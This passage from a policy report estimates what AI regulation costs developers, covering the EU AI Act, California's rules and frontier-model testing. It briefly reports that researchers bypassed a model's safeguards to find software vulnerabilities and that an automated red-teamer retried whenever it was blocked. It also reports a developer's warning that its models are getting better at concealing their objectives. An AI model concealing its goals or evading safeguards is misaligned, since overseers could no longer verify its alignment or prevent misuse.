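The €31 billion figure was still in use after the dispute. The Parliament Magazine put it in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, whose list of references begins with the 2021 study. The list also includes a 2025 German AI Association study that put the annual cost at €300,000, about four times the running cost that Renda and colleagues expected.

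DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, has put the cost at €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues give the same figure as their upper estimate for the whole world in 2025 if 10 percent of AI is high-risk. Their corresponding estimate for the EU is €726 million. If the association took its figure from their study, it quoted a worldwide cost about four and a half times the European one.

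### The Commission's 2025 figures

When the European Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) stated that no reliable calculations of compliance costs existed because most of the Act did not yet apply. It also acknowledged that costs would rise significantly if firms had to comply without technical standards, which were late. It repeated the 2021 figure of about €10,000 per system and gave no new estimate.

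The staff offered a percentage increase instead of a new estimate. They surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and 44 replied. Asked what would happen without standards, 20 percent of those answering expected their costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected a rise of 20 to 50 percent. The rest gave no figure. The staff estimated an average rise of 34 percent.

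The 34 percent average can be reproduced exactly by assigning each group the middle of its range (80 percent for the top group) and counting everyone who gave no figure as expecting no rise. Excluding those who gave no figure raises the average to 57 percent. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 15 or 30 respondents, so neither average deserves much weight. A 34 percent rise on the official €10,000 would bring the cost per system to €13,400, and a 57 percent rise would bring it to €15,700.

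The staff used the 34 percent to work out what the proposal would save. Their savings for businesses add up to €429.4 million a year at most, just under the €429.5 million that the Commission quoted:

| Change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to train staff in AI literacy | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| High-risk duties wait for standards | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
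| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of exempted systems | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |

More than half of the maximum saving comes from the literacy duty, which applied to every company that provides or uses AI, whether or not its systems are high-risk. Parliament and the member states added this duty during negotiations, so the 2021 estimates did not include it. The €1,000 per company is the staff's own judgement. Most of the remaining saving comes from postponement, which avoids extra costs only while the standards are missing and does not make the duties cheaper.

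The estimated €2.5 million direct saving on paperwork for high-risk products is tiny by comparison and probably too high. The staff counted 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41 percent use AI, that a third of those develop it and that a tenth of those developers fall under the Act. Those assumptions give about 520 companies rather than 1,250.

Commission staff estimate that at most 7,425 companies in the EU develop high-risk AI. If each had 50 employees, one product and no quality system, they would together spend €1.6 billion to €2.4 billion in the first year, based on the 2021 study's figures. If only one in five lacked a quality system, those companies alone would spend €320 million to €470 million. By comparison, the Commission estimates that compliance and verification would cost €200 million to €600 million a year, assuming that standards are available.

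### California's hours and three language models

American officials have also estimated compliance costs. California's privacy regulator drafted rules that would make businesses assess the risks of processing personal data and let consumers opt out of automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. These uses overlap with the EU's high-risk list. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports the official figures as of March 2025.

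Economists working for California estimated that a company's first year of risk assessments would take 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They estimated that complying with the rules on automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000. The combined 360 to 480 hours are not far from the EU study's 343, but the assumed wages are much higher. At the Californian programmer's rate, the EU study's hours would cost about €26,600 instead of €10,977.

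Rinehart suspected that the official hours were too low. He asked three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to play a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the time.

| Task | Official hours | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |

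Claude's and Grok's estimates of first-year hours for risk assessments were three to five times the official figure. ChatGPT's range included the official figure for risk assessments, and its range for automated decisions was mostly below the official one. All three models' estimates of the work in later years were higher than the state's, which was the most consistent result.

The models' estimates are still weak evidence. The models had no time records from companies that had done the work, and any of them may have repeated complaints about regulation from its training data. For the same task, the highest estimate is more than six times the lowest. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the models' answers as a gut check.

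His simpler objection, about wages, is more persuasive. Small companies often hire outside specialists, and at the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity consultants, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760. He also cited a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found large errors in official estimates. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

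His ten-year totals are unreliable. He valued the official cost of risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over a decade. The state expected $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, or less than $0.8 billion in total before discounting. His figures match the result of multiplying that ten-year sum by a ten-year discount factor of about 9.2, which counts the decade twice. The totals he derived from the models' hours are probably inflated in the same way.

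### The estimates side by side

| Source and year | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | One €170,000 system, no existing practice | €29,277 a year |
| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | Same system, existing practice deducted | €18,629 a year |
| European Commission, 2021, repeated in 2025 | One system, firm follows normal business procedures | About €10,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases |
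| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | 50 employees, no quality system, one product | €216,000–319,000 in the first year |
| Mueller, 2021 | €10 million turnover, no quality system, one product | Up to €400,000 |
| California's official assessment, as of 2025 | One business, risk assessment only, staff do the work | $6,768 in the first year |
| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | EU, 2021–2025, 10% of AI high-risk, existing practice deducted, fast growth | €2.4 billion |
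| Mueller, 2021 | EU, 2021–2025, all AI, no existing practice, fast growth | €31 billion |

Estimates of the total cost for the EU vary mainly because they assume different shares of AI are high-risk. The highest total in the table is about 13 times the lowest. Raising the share from 10 to 100 percent increases the total tenfold, while ignoring existing practice increases it by only about 30 percent.

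A company's compliance cost depends most on whether it already has a quality management system. A provider that has one may pay tens of thousands of euros, while a provider that must build one may pay several hundred thousand. The share of AI products classed as high-risk has drawn more debate, but it affects how many companies pay rather than how much each one pays. Whether a start-up falls behind an established rival therefore depends far more on whether the rival already has a quality management system.

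## Estimated costs for developers of the largest models

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost thousands of times as much to build as the €170,000 system in the 2021 study. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published in December 2023 by The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, estimated that compliance would take only a small share of such a budget. It appeared just before the final negotiations on the AI Act, when critics feared that negotiators would exempt general-purpose models. The Future Society argued for stricter rules than those proposed, and Mueller's think tank had argued for looser ones.

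### The 2023 estimate

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text then under negotiation. The article would have required every provider of a large general-purpose model to test it with help from independent experts, write extensive technical documentation and set up a quality management system. The Future Society left out work that developers already did, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, and counted three new costs.

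The cost estimate for internal evaluation is based on five extra employees working for three months. Three are legal or operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on €424,906, the highest salary found in an Anthropic job advertisement. Their pay for the three months comes to about €362,500. The estimate also assumes that each tenfold increase in training computation would lengthen the work by a third.

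The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation of an ordinary model would take a month. The developer would pay for ten expert-days at $3,000 each and €30,000 in fees, and assign one and a half of its own staff to help, for a total of about €92,000. Evaluating a model trained with 10^26 operations would take three months and cost about €216,000. The Future Society also expected some models to fail and need a second evaluation, and put the odds at 10 percent for a model trained with 10^24 operations, 50 percent for 10^25 and 90 percent for 10^26.

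Documentation and quality management came to a flat €360,000, nearly all of it the €330,000 from the 2021 study.

| | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
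| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €234.5 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance as a share | 1.36% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The Future Society published 1.34 percent for the smallest model, apparently because it rounded each part down before adding.

The compliance cost rises 1.7-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the investment rises 33-fold. Documentation costs the same for both, and internal evaluation takes less than twice as long for the largest. Spending on chips and other hardware grows in proportion to the computation, from about €19 million to €1.9 billion.

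The falling share therefore depends heavily on the assumption that testing grows by only a third at each step. The Future Society wrote that this matched observed practice but gave no data. If internal testing instead grew in proportion to computation, it would cost €36 million for the largest model and bring the total to about 1.9 percent of investment, a higher share than for the smallest model. Actual testing probably grows at a rate between these two, because a developer can reuse many tests from one model to the next but has to write new ones for each new ability.

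### What counts as the cost of a model

Compliance costs as a share of investment depend as much on the investment figures as on the compliance figures. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips toward a single model, arguing that raising the capital is the real obstacle for developers. But a company that buys a cluster normally trains several models on it. If the price were split across three models, the share would rise from 0.07 to 0.2 percent for the largest model and from 1.4 to 1.7 percent for the smallest.

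Other accounting methods give much lower training costs. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counted only electricity and the wear on the chips during the final training run. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a law paper, put the cost of a 10^26 training run in 2023 at roughly $100 million, about a twentieth of The Future Society's investment figure. The Future Society's largest compliance cost is $1.5 million (at the rate its figures imply, about €0.92 to the dollar), or 1.5 percent of that $100 million.

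Compliance costs are an even larger share of development spending under the narrowest accounting. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on its V3 model. The Future Society's estimated compliance cost for the smallest model it considered would be 15 percent of that. But Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, objected that DeepSeek had left out the cost of a stronger model that it used to improve V3. They recommended counting all the experiments and discarded versions behind a model, which would lower the compliance share.

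For a company with billions of euros' worth of chips, the compliance share is small by any method. The choice of method matters more for a company that rents computers to train a model just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. At a tenth of $100 million, the run would cost $10 million, and The Future Society's estimate of €981,000 would add about 11 percent, or less if the company also counts staff and experiments in the model's cost. As chips do more work per dollar each year, firms with less money will reach the threshold. Unlike the American state laws, the EU threshold has no revenue condition, so a gap between large and small model developers is more likely in the EU.

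### The duties that became law

The final Act dropped Article 28b. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, so they do not apply to the 10^24 model, for which The Future Society found the highest share. Providers of models above the threshold must also notify the Commission within two weeks. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, they may have to do so before training ends, because they plan their computing in advance.

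The detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the European Commission describes the safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Negotiators had discussed dropping outside evaluation, but *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final version made it mandatory for signatories. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers that release frequent small updates probably gain most from the first exception.

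The code also creates ongoing work whose cost The Future Society did not estimate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists incident reports, due within two days when critical infrastructure is affected, and safety records that signatories must keep for at least ten years. A one-off cost per model cannot account for this work, because a company needs people on call for as long as the model is in use.

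### A 2026 version of the estimate

Testing has grown since 2023. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards in a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws. That is more than 125 eight-hour days, compared with the 57 days of outside experts' time that The Future Society had allowed for its largest model, including repeat evaluations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic did not say how many people that was.

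The following estimate is for one model at a leading developer in 2026. The bounty hours come from Anthropic, and the daily rate and salary come from The Future Society. The other quantities are deliberately high assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | 50 people for six months at $460,000 a year | $11.5 million |
| Outside evaluation | 1,200 expert-days at $3,000 | $3.6 million |
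| Bug bounty | 1,000 hours at the same daily rate | $0.4 million |
| Round-the-clock incident monitoring | 10 people for a year at $460,000 | $4.6 million |
| Documentation and quality management | Ten times The Future Society's figure | $3.9 million |
| Total | | $24 million |

That is about 16 times The Future Society's highest total. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. The compliance cost would be 2.4 percent of a $1 billion budget. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used a round figure of $10 billion for a model trained in 2025 to explain how AI companies make money, as quoted by Dubach in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. The compliance cost would be 0.24 percent of that amount.

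Anthropic's accounts give a similar result. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate of spending, paying the full $24 million for each of four models a year would equal about half a percent of its annual computing and infrastructure expense.

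Neither estimate includes the cost of computing for the tests, which may grow with the model. If the tests used 1 percent of the training budget, the total would be $34 million for the $1 billion model and $124 million for the $10 billion one. For the larger model, that would be 1.2 percent of the training budget instead of 0.24 percent, and the share would stay above 1 percent however large the models became.

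Even the higher shares would do little to slow a developer down. At Cottier and colleagues' growth rate, training budgets rise by 2.4 percent about every ten days. A developer that diverted that share from training to testing would have the training budget that an otherwise identical rival had about ten days earlier. The $24 million is also a total cost, and the incremental cost is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

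Better figures would require developers to publish their spending. Casper and colleagues proposed that developers submit itemised, auditable reports of what they spend on each model. Developers could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society if they justified each exclusion. Without this exemption, more safety testing could push a model over a legal cost threshold. Researchers could use the lists of exclusions to see what safety work costs.

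### Delays, restrictions and weaker answers

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show several costs that do not appear in a testing budget. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to all users once it had developed strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for the selected group.

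Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions overall, but most biology and chemistry requests went to the older model, so a drug company got much less from the new one than a law firm did.

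According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic could have held the model back until its classifiers were more precise, but chose not to because this would have delayed access for everyone. A safeguard can therefore delay a product or make it less useful, and a study that counted only launch dates would miss the loss of usefulness.

Anthropic also began keeping all customer traffic on these models for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that some independent testers withheld their confidential test questions because of this. Others could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused their requests or passed them to Opus 4.8. This made it harder for Anthropic to prove to customers how good its product was.

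On 12 June, after researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, the United States imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

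| Step | Whose decision | What it cost Anthropic or its users |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected groups only, from April | Anthropic | Wider sales for about two months |
| Classifiers that pass requests to an older model | Anthropic | Weaker answers, mainly on security, biology and chemistry |
| Keeping customer data for 30 days | Anthropic | Customers and testers who will not share data |
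| Export controls, 12 June to 1 July | US government | 19 days without its best models |
| Stricter classifier, in place by 1 July | Anthropic, with the government | More false alarms in ordinary coding |
| Government testing before future releases | Anthropic, as a public commitment | Staff, computing and possibly time |

Anthropic presented the first three steps as its own decisions, but the AI Act already required developers of such models to reduce serious risks, and the classifiers presumably help Anthropic comply. It is unclear whether the stricter classifier was voluntary. No published order required it, but Anthropic built it with the government while its models were offline.

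The suspension probably cost far more than any testing. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If a fifth of that had depended on the new models and no customer had switched to an older Claude model, the 19-day suspension would have cost about $340 million, or 14 times the $24 million estimate. Many customers probably did switch, so the real loss was likely smaller, but even a tenth of that amount would exceed $24 million.

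The order also applied to only one company. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If it is right, the government took an American product off the market while foreign customers could get the same capability from a Chinese one. This is the clearest case so far of a safety measure that put one AI developer at a disadvantage to its rivals, but because it was an emergency order, it is weak evidence about the cost of general rules. Anthropic later asked for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers.

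It is harder to tell whether the safeguards lost Anthropic customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's prospectus, put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. Mowshowitz thought this weak compared with OpenAI and mentioned customers' problems with data retention as one reason, alongside disappointing Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI and possibly a seasonal dip. With so many possible reasons, nobody can say how much of the slowdown safety measures caused.

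The fear of falling behind has nevertheless changed what Anthropic promises. In its 2023 safety policy, the company pledged never to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the pledge was untenable while less careful rivals continued. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. Mowshowitz similarly read the prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. Kaplan's explanation is evidence of what executives expect from rivals, but nobody knows how much ground Anthropic would have lost by pausing, because it never did.

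### State laws, insurance and investors

The same estimates give a rough cost of the American state laws for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold that starts with no safety paperwork. The Future Society's figure for documentation and quality management is €360,000, or about $390,000. If Illinois's yearly audit costs about as much as a single three-month outside evaluation, which The Future Society puts at about $235,000, the total is $625,000, or 0.13 percent of revenue. Auditing whether a company follows its own safety framework is different work from testing a model, so the real cost could be well above or below this.

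New York's charge to developers for its supervising office could exceed the cost of the paperwork. California once considered a board to set standards for children's use of AI, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts its expected cost to the state at $7.5 million to $15 million a year. If New York's office cost the same and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million to $2.5 million. That is 0.25 to 0.5 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, but less than 0.01 percent for one with $30 billion in revenue. Dividing the bill in proportion to revenue would remove this difference.

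Liability for accidents could far exceed all these sums. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Developers would face such claims even without safety rules, so liability is mostly not an incremental cost of compliance. Rules may even reduce liability if tests and audits prevent an accident or help a company show that it took reasonable care.

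The filing also helps show the budgets against which investors will weigh safety work. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, and Mowshowitz put its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Compared with either figure, $24 million per model looks trivial. A delay looks much more expensive, because the company must keep paying for its computers while a finished model earns nothing.

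Anthropic also has unusual legal room to accept such costs. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of responsible AI development. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus nevertheless played down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. A rival with an ordinary charter might find the same costs harder to defend to its shareholders, which is one reason voluntary spending may not spread unless a rule requires it.

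### Letting AI do the compliance work

All these estimates are based on the cost of human labour, but AI may soon do much of the work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will be able to run safety tests, monitor for incidents, compile transparency reports and correspond with regulators. If so, forecasts based on today's salaries overstate the cost of rules that start in a few years. Developers have already automated part of the work. For example, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated red-teamer that could try to break the safeguards over 400 turns of conversation, starting again whenever they blocked it.

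The saving would matter most to small developers. If AI cut the illustrative fixed cost of €300,000 by 90 percent, a firm with €2 million in revenue would spend 1.5 percent of its revenue on compliance instead of 15 percent.

The paper proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In its example, the duty to check whether a model could help someone engineer a pathogen begins one month after an official finds that a suitable automated test exists. The test must have false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1 percent, be available to every affected firm and cost no more than $10,000 per model. The Future Society's cheapest outside evaluation costs about 11 times that limit. Unlike revenue and computing thresholds, which exempt small firms, the trigger would limit the cost for every firm.

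It could also leave the public unprotected for a time, since AI may develop a dangerous ability before there is software to test for it. The paper acknowledges this and notes that officials would struggle to measure how much a tool saves. It warns that if only a few companies sold approved tools, they could charge high prices and keep much of the saving.

Some costs would remain even with perfect software. Regulators may insist on human testers, and they have reason to. The bug bounty on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. AI also cannot shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as the paper's example of a rule that a developer must hold back its most advanced model for six months before distributing it.

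Automated testing is also only as reliable as the AI that does it. Anthropic warned investors that its models perform a growing share of its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also said its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. A regulator that accepted a model's report on its successor would need an independent way to check it, and a developer would have to pay people to do the checking.

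## What firms say in surveys and interviews

The cost figures so far are analysts' estimates of what compliance should cost. Other researchers have asked the firms themselves, and most of the answers quoted in Europe come from four sources. Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covered start-ups and venture capital funds while the AI Act was still a draft. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed AI providers about the coming technical standards. The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, commissioned polls on both sides of the Atlantic. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed companies and civil society groups.

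| Study | Organiser or sponsor | Who answered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liebl and Klein | appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI | 113 start-ups in six countries, 15 venture capital funds | October to December 2022 |
| Kilian and colleagues | German AI Association, General Catalyst Institute | 23 organisations with 5 to 4,000 employees | Published March 2025 |
| The App Association | The association, which hired the pollster TechnoMetrica | Over 1,000 small and medium-sized technology firms in the EU, UK and US | Published October 2025 |
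| Hacker and colleagues | Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation | 15 interviews, plus a workshop with 15 participants | September and October 2025 |

Three of the four studies have ties to the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 AI companies. It helped appliedAI distribute the 2022 questionnaire, co-sponsored the 23 interviews and gave the Bertelsmann researchers access to its contacts. Robert Kilian sits on its board and co-wrote two of the studies. He also runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems and would gain from strict rules, so he has competing interests. Agreement among these three studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated samples would be.

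### Threats to stop or leave

About 33 percent of the 113 start-ups expected their main product to be high-risk. ActuIA, a French news site, reports that another 15 percent were unsure, which explains the range of 33 to 50 percent that Liebl and Klein published. They contrasted this range with the Commission's assumption of 5 to 15 percent, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the Commission estimated a share of all AI systems and each start-up classified only its main product. The law also changed after the survey. The final Act exempts systems in the listed high-risk uses if they pose no significant risk, so some of these start-ups' products may no longer count as high-risk.

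Liebl and Klein then asked what impact the start-ups foresaw and how they would respond. Respondents could tick several answers:

- a positive impact
- a neutral one
- no effect
- slower development
- an end to their AI work
- a move of their AI activities outside the EU

About 51 percent expected to slow down, and about 16 percent expected a positive impact. The share that would give up AI or relocate is 16 percent in the report's summary and about 12 percent in its body. Both figures may come from the same 18 answers, counted as a share of the 113 firms (15.9 percent) or of all 142 answers (12.7 percent). Neither figure separates firms that would relocate from those that would give up AI.

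The questionnaire was biased towards negative answers. Just before this question, respondents had rated the difficulty of 15 legal duties. The "neutral" option was that compliance costs outweigh the benefits, so firms that expected the two to balance had no suitable answer. About a third of the start-ups had not familiarised themselves with the Act before the survey and relied on a short summary. Moving would also achieve little, because the Act applies according to where a product is sold.

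The start-ups also chose whether to reply. Liebl and Klein cite an estimate of 1,600 AI start-ups across Europe in 2019, so if only those eighteen wanted to stop or leave, the true share would be about 1 percent. The real figure is probably higher, but the survey doesn't show by how much. Even sincere answers are likely to overstate departures, because threatening to leave takes no effort, while moving means finding new staff and premises.

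The results for investors rest on even fewer respondents. Liebl and Klein report that 11 of the 15 funds (73 percent) expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive. When asked how they would move their money, funds could choose more AI investment in Europe, more AI investment elsewhere, more investment in European firms without AI, or "other", so a fund that planned no change had to write that in. The percentages in ActuIA's account match eight answers for European firms without AI, seven for AI outside Europe and three for AI in Europe. One fund said it had already shifted its first large high-risk European investment to the United States because of the expected rules.

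### What firms expect to pay

Only 63 of the start-ups estimated their compliance cost. Half of those estimates were between €160,000 and €330,000, and about a fifth were higher. ActuIA reports that six firms, or 9.5 percent, estimated more than €500,000.

Liebl and Klein took this as support for the official estimate, but the question had first quoted that estimate, which was €193,000 to €330,050 for a firm without a quality management system and €159,000 to €202,000 for a firm with one. People who have just read a number tend to answer close to it, and the range that half of the respondents chose runs almost exactly from the lowest quoted figure to the highest. The questionnaire also presented the higher range as the cost for 50 employees, although the 2021 study by Renda and colleagues had calculated it for 100. A French start-up with four employees replied that it could not estimate the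 cost because nobody there handled quality.

The companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 percent of management's time. A medical technology company put certification alone at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies expected €200,000 to €300,000 a year. These figures are all well above the €71,400 a year that Renda and colleagues allowed for running a quality system, but the companies were forecasting the cost of meeting unfinished standards. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* summarizes the interviews but puts the yearly cost for small and medium-sized firms at about €200,000 or more, starting at twice the lowest staff cost in the study.

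Firms also find it hard to separate the effects of the AI Act from those of other laws. Liebl and Klein interviewed the founder of a health start-up developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care. The founder expected to pay a notified body €300,000 to €400,000 and wait about 12 months, and was seriously considering switching to AI for music. Both the fee and the wait came from the EU's existing rules on medical devices, and the founder could not estimate what the AI Act would add. The start-up had already cancelled another project, which forecast hospitals' demand for blood, because the hospitals' data protection officers had no way to give it access to the training data.

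### Delays and calculated losses

The most quoted recent figures come from an App Association survey in which 58 percent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays caused by regulation. The association put the average loss at €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm. TechRound's *Experts Comment* dates the survey to February 2026 and attributes the losses to legal uncertainty. But according to Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, the association released it on 9 October 2025, and its report attributes the losses to delayed access to AI models and delayed launches.

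At the time, the high-risk duties were still ten months away under the original timetable. Some firms may have been preparing for them, but the association was complaining about much more than the AI Act, including the GDPR, the EU's Digital Markets Act and two British laws. One member it quotes objects that Apple had withheld new features from European users.

The poll also covered American developers, a comparison most surveys lack. Of these, 44 percent reported delays tied to regulation, although the United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. That is only 14 percentage points below the European figure of 58 percent. The gap may partly reflect differences in severity, since most of the Americans called their delays moderate, or in the kinds of firm that answered. According to Jones, a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features, while 60 percent had not.

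About 60 percent of the EU and UK firms also reported delayed access to the most advanced models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counted releases and found that developers delayed or withheld 11 percent in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Both findings can be true because one late release of a popular model affects thousands of firms.

The loss figures are weaker than the percentages, because no firm reported them. The association calculated them from a median revenue of $2.15 million and median operating expenses of $1.75 million. For lost revenue, it assumed that the 29 percent of firms that lose clients lose 5 to 10 percent of their sales. For lost savings, it used

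lost savings = operating expenses × delay in years × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70

The four factors are the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays, the assumed share of savings that depend on the delayed models, and the share that firms cannot recover by other means. The formula leaves out how much AI saves. The same poll gives a median saving of 8.9 percent, which would be about $156,000 a year for this firm. The association's figure for a year's delay is $313,000, twice everything the firm saves with AI. Adding the missing factor changes the result considerably:

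| Yearly average per firm | As published | With the 8.9 percent saving included |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $31,000 to $62,000 | $31,000 to $62,000 |
| Lost savings, 3 to 12 months' delay | $78,000 to $313,000 | $7,000 to $28,000 |
| Total | $109,000 to $375,000 | $38,000 to $90,000 |

In euros, the corrected total is about €33,000 to €77,000. That may be too high, because the 29 percent appears to describe only developers who had already had a delay. Applying it only to the 58 percent who had would lower the total to between $25,000 and $64,000. Even the lower total depends on the association's assumptions about lost sales.

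In the same poll, 76 percent of respondents thought regulation at least moderately affects AI adoption, but only about 17 percent thought it significantly hinders or blocks it, according to the App Association's press release *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*.

### Duplicated work and avoided products

The Bertelsmann study gives no percentages. Jana Costas, who led the empirical part, and her team interviewed people from banking, health care, manufacturing, law and other fields, chosen to cover a range of views. Such interviews can reveal a problem and how it arises, but not how many firms have it. Some participants spoke on the record for their companies, so they had a reason to say what they wanted legislators to hear.

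That makes the companies' support for the Act more believable, because they might have been expected to complain. SAP, the German software company, preferred one European law to 27 national ones and contrasted this with the United States, where each state is making its own rules. BMW welcomed the aim of trustworthy AI. Most companies also accepted stricter rules for riskier uses in principle, though many found the boundaries unclear.

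The firms' strongest complaint was about doing the same work twice. N26, a German online bank, estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with the risk rules German banks already follow, and said the Act's separate requirements would force it to duplicate documents. Tiplu, a maker of hospital software, made the same point about medical device law and said that only human oversight was really new.

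The 90 percent is one interviewee's rough estimate, and the extra cost it implies depends on whether supervisors accept the bank's existing documents. For a full set of documents costing €300,000, for example, the extra cost would be about €30,000 if supervisors accepted them, but could approach €300,000 if they insisted on a separate file in another format. Hacker and colleagues point out that the Act already lets banks use their existing governance systems to meet much of the quality management duty. The overlap is a nuisance to N26, but it also gives the bank an advantage over a start-up that sells credit-scoring software and has no such records to reuse.

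Some companies told the researchers that they limit or avoid high-risk AI even when they lose business by doing so. The study does not give the number of these companies or the value of the products they gave up. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment software maker Empion, described customers who also hesitated because they feared breaking the law later. She said Empion was not losing deals over this because it had learned to answer their concerns, and she called the coming requirements "by no means unfeasible".

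Zerhusen also said that companies that take the law seriously are at a disadvantage because others ignore it while no authority enforces it. Enforcing the law would narrow that gap, as would loosening it.

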